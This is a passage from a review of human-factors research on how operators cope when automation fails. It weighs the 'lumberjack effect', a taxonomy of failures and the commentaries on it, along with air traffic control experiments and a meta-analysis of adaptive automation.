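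| Any behaviour of the automation that the operator does not expect | Yes | Yes, if the crew expected the procedure to continue |

Under the first definition, the Halden experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, so its null results do not count against the model. But that definition also excludes Flight 1951, the kind of accident defenders cite as evidence that the effect matters outside the laboratory.

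Wickens has not kept to the first definition. In his 2021 talk for NASA, he listed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures in which automation does not act as people expect, which fits the third definition. Skraaning and Jamieson consider the third definition too broad, because almost any bad outcome could count as an automation failure and researchers could be left unsure what they were studying.

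An earlier experiment from the same talk also depends on a wider definition than the first. Participants in Michigan moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guide line on the display, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly during several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. A warning about nearby hazards also failed. Participants working by hand received wrong coordinates too.

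The autopilot improved routine performance more than the guide line did, but it also did more harm when the coordinates were wrong. The guide line alone improved routine performance and did little harm on the failure trial. These results support the lumberjack effect, although the failure was largely systemic because the autopilot followed a wrong line rather than breaking down. Anyone who accepts this experiment as a test of that effect cannot dismiss the Halden experiment merely because its fault began outside the automation.

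The robot's autopilot moved the arm towards the table, whereas the procedure system at Halden stopped when it could not continue. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them and regard any loss of its support as a failure. By that standard the Halden crews did face an automation failure, though it was easier to notice than a wrong action.

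A pilot sees the same loss of thrust whether a false reading or a programming error caused it, so defining an automation failure by where the fault began cannot settle what the experiment tested. Predicting how an operator will respond requires knowing whether the automation stops or acts wrongly, and what signs of trouble the operator can see.

### Do the categories help?

Loft praised the taxonomy as innovative but pointed out that its categories overlap. For instance, a programming error that produces bad advice is an elementary failure, but misleading support is an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they grouped failures by mechanism, not by their effect on operators. An elementary failure involves losing a function, whereas a breakdown comes from a weakness in the interaction's design. They added that designers usually create hidden modes intentionally but do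 not intend logic errors.

Some overlap between the categories remains. Skraaning and Jamieson list faulty sensors under systemic failures, but they classify Midwest Express Flight 490, on which icing left the crew without a reliable airspeed reading, as an elementary failure. After reading a commentator's account of Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, they were willing to move a mechanism they had regarded as a pilot's misconception into the elementary category. Having two teams classify the same accidents independently would show how much such judgements vary.

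Endsley's more basic objection was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each category. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded the point. They said they were using realistic simulators to study how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. They planned to find out whether these failures cause problems and, if so, to test remedies.

Endsley also thought the taxonomy blamed operators for mistakes that designers and organisations had caused. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worried that people could use it to assign blame, whatever its purpose. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that their list of human slips already mentioned poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload as causes, but they changed some of the wording.

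### How much of the system to include

Several commentators wanted to look beyond the automation. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* placed failures within a system of many people and machines. Barrett Caldwell argued that automation is only one component of a system and that safety depends on the whole. He recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate each one for probability, severity and how hard it is to detect.

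Engineers often multiply the three ratings to rank the risks. A failure that scores 2 out of 10 for probability, 9 for severity and 3 for difficulty of detection would have a risk score of 2 × 9 × 3 = 54. If more automation made operators less likely to notice the failure, raising the detection rating to 6, the score would double to 108. The detection rating is difficult to estimate, and Caldwell thought research on the lumberjack effect could help.

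His proposal gives the experiments a practical use even if the lumberjack effect is not universal, because a designer could use evidence about how quickly crews detect a particular failure. But multiplying ratings does not make them precise, and analysts can rate only the failures they have thought of. Skraaning and Jamieson also warned that the method typically considers one failure at a time. They agreed with Caldwell that automation failure is the wrong level of analysis for designing a whole system, and said they had proposed the taxonomy to improve experiments.

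Randall Mumaw's commentary *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses instead on how displays convey what automation is doing, including when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. For Flight 1951, this means asking how the cockpit could have made clear that the autothrottle was behaving as if the aircraft were landing. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this focus was too narrow because researchers also need to understand how automation fails before they can choose a remedy.

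### A probability or a universal rule

Endsley called the rejection of the lumberjack effect unsupported. She criticised the Halden experiment's methods and argued that more automation makes problems with awareness and recovery more likely but does not always cause them, so a few experiments that find no effect do not refute the lumberjack effect.

Suppose more automation raises the chance that a crew misses a failure from 10 to 20 per cent. With eight crews in each condition, the expected number of missed failures would be 0.8 with less automation and 1.6 with more. An experiment of that size could easily show no difference, even though the risk had doubled.

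Endsley also reviewed 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had documented, and found problems with awareness or being out of the loop in 58 per cent of them. Only 8 per cent involved false inputs that made the automation perform incorrectly, as false sensor data did on Flight 1951, while 61 per cent involved complex logic that did not behave as expected or as the situation required. As with other accident reports, the percentages do not show how often crews with less automation have similar problems.

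Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the lumberjack model makes universal predictions about the effects of automation. They argued that if competing tasks, displays or training change those effects, the model's defenders should either show that the predictions still hold in realistic settings or revise the model.

Endsley is right that a probabilistic prediction can hold despite exceptions. But calling the effect probabilistic makes it harder to refute unless its defenders state how much the risk should rise.

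### How experiments present failures

Loft's criticism of experimental practice also applied to his own work. In most studies, participants see a fixed number of failures at random times. In his group's simulations of air traffic control and submarine track management, for example, participants can see no reason for the automation's mistakes. They can learn how often it fails, but not the circumstances in which it is likely to fail.

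At work, reliability often depends on those circumstances. An operator may learn that a sensor is unreliable in heavy rain and watch it more closely when rain begins. An experiment with random failures removes this opportunity, so it may exaggerate how badly experienced operators would cope with a failure they could have anticipated.

Repeated failures can have the opposite effect, because people often miss the first failure of a reliable system and detect later ones better. An experiment with several failures in one session may therefore underestimate the harm from a rare failure. This concern applies to many laboratory experiments and to Halden, where valves stuck repeatedly.

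Researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that pilots regularly face failures, malfunctions and systems that do not work as expected. This is consistent with Loft's point about rare failures, because a pilot may deal with malfunctions often while any one automated function almost never fails. An experiment can reproduce this by presenting various minor problems before the first failure of the function under study.

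Research on automated driving has also used a narrow range of failures. In a commentary that Skraaning and Jamieson summarise, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies and matched 93 failure events to the taxonomy. They classed 82 as interaction breakdowns involving unexpected or hidden modes, and said that elementary failures could have caused the takeovers in 22. These counts add up to more than 93, so they overlap. Only two studies used systemic failures.

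The review partly corrects Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suggested that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of a function. In driving research, unexpected modes were much more common. But the review supports their complaint that researchers have neglected systemic failures, and none of the commentators argued that the usual range of failures was representative.

### New evidence from air traffic control

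Fitri Trapsilawati's air traffic control experiments, published in 2021 with Wickens and others, avoided two of the weaknesses critics identified. They measured participants' responses to the first failure and tested awareness with questions about the current state of the airspace. All 48 participants had air traffic control experience, though they may not all have been working controllers.

Participants had to keep aircraft safely apart. An aid recommended manoeuvres, such as a climb, when two aircraft were in conflict. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one of them into conflict with a third aircraft. Only half the participants had a display showing the aircraft's vertical positions.

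According to Wickens, the aid greatly improved performance while its advice was right and greatly harmed it when the aid first failed. The vertical display greatly reduced that harm and improved awareness. Wickens credits the display's transparency, but the display also added height information that controllers could use to find conflicts themselves. The benefit may therefore have come more from better traffic information than from a better understanding of the aid.

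The experiments also did not compare failures at different degrees of automation. Wickens acknowledged that they did not test the failure of a less automated aid that only helped controllers assess the situation, and that the full experiment remained to be done. The experiments show that bad advice can worsen the performance of people with relevant experience, but not that the effect grows with the degree of automation.

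Studying first failures also requires many participants, because each person can experience only one. Suppose a study has 24 people in each group, and half of those without the display resolve the conflict. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant benefit only if about 87 per cent of those with the display resolved it.

In the talk, Wickens also reported progress towards predicting the size of an effect. A computer model accurately predicted how much performance suffered when the robotic arm's guidance was wrong. It estimates how likely people are to look at each part of a display, based on:

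- how noticeable that part is;
- how much effort it takes to look there;
- how often they expect something to happen there;
- how important the information is.

Someone who has seen only perfect guidance expects few errors, checks the arm's path less often and may miss the first mistake. But the model also requires information about the display and the task, so its success does not show that stages and levels alone can predict the size of a loss. It would also have to work on tasks other than the robotic arm before designers could rely on it more widely.

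### A new meta-analysis of a different question

In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which changes how work is divided between people and machines during a task. For example, it might take over some tasks when an operator is overloaded and return them later. Johnson compared adaptive systems with manual work or with automation that stayed at one level.

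The average benefits, in standard deviations, were approximately as follows:

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

This meta-analysis estimates the size of effects, which the 2014 one did not. But it cannot replace the earlier work because it does not test whether a higher degree of automation makes people worse at handling failures. Its safety category combines detecting critical events, awareness and recovery, so the average of 0.30 does not show how much recovery improved.

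As in the 2014 meta-analysis, including manual work in the comparison can also make the benefit of having any automation look like the benefit of one kind of automation. To show that changing the level of automation during a task helps, researchers need to compare it only with fixed automation.

None of the studies Johnson reviewed measured whether people retained their skills over a long period. Two tested manual performance after people had used adaptive automation. One found no significant difference from static support, and the other suggested a slight decline.

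As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an update of the 2014 meta-analysis of the degree of automation, or a Bayesian reanalysis of the earlier experiments with professionals. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared several degrees of automation among licensed operators and also made the automation itself fail.

### How people now use the 2014 result

In his 2021 talk, Wickens used the 2014 meta-analysis as the main evidence for the lumberjack effect. He called the decline in awareness significant but weak, and noted that its correlation with performance does not prove causation. He did not mention the Halden results or the dispute over them when he presented this evidence, although he had co-written the critique of the Halden experiment a year earlier. Engineers would not learn from that presentation that researchers disagreed about whether the effect applied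 to complex work.

Johnson was less cautious. She cited the 2014 paper as showing "clear trade-offs", with more automation improving routine performance but reducing awareness and recovery from failure. She did not mention the dispute when introducing the result. Her description is too strong for the findings on recovery, because four of the nine experiments behind them showed no deterioration.

Xing and Hughes Green took a very different view when writing about nuclear regulation in the special issue. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, they agreed that results from simple laboratory tasks generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. They explained that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both experiments and operating experience as a technical basis for its work. Their doubts are a good reason to ask for evidence from realistic settings,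 but too few experiments have compared degrees of automation in those settings to show that the laboratory predictions generally fail there.
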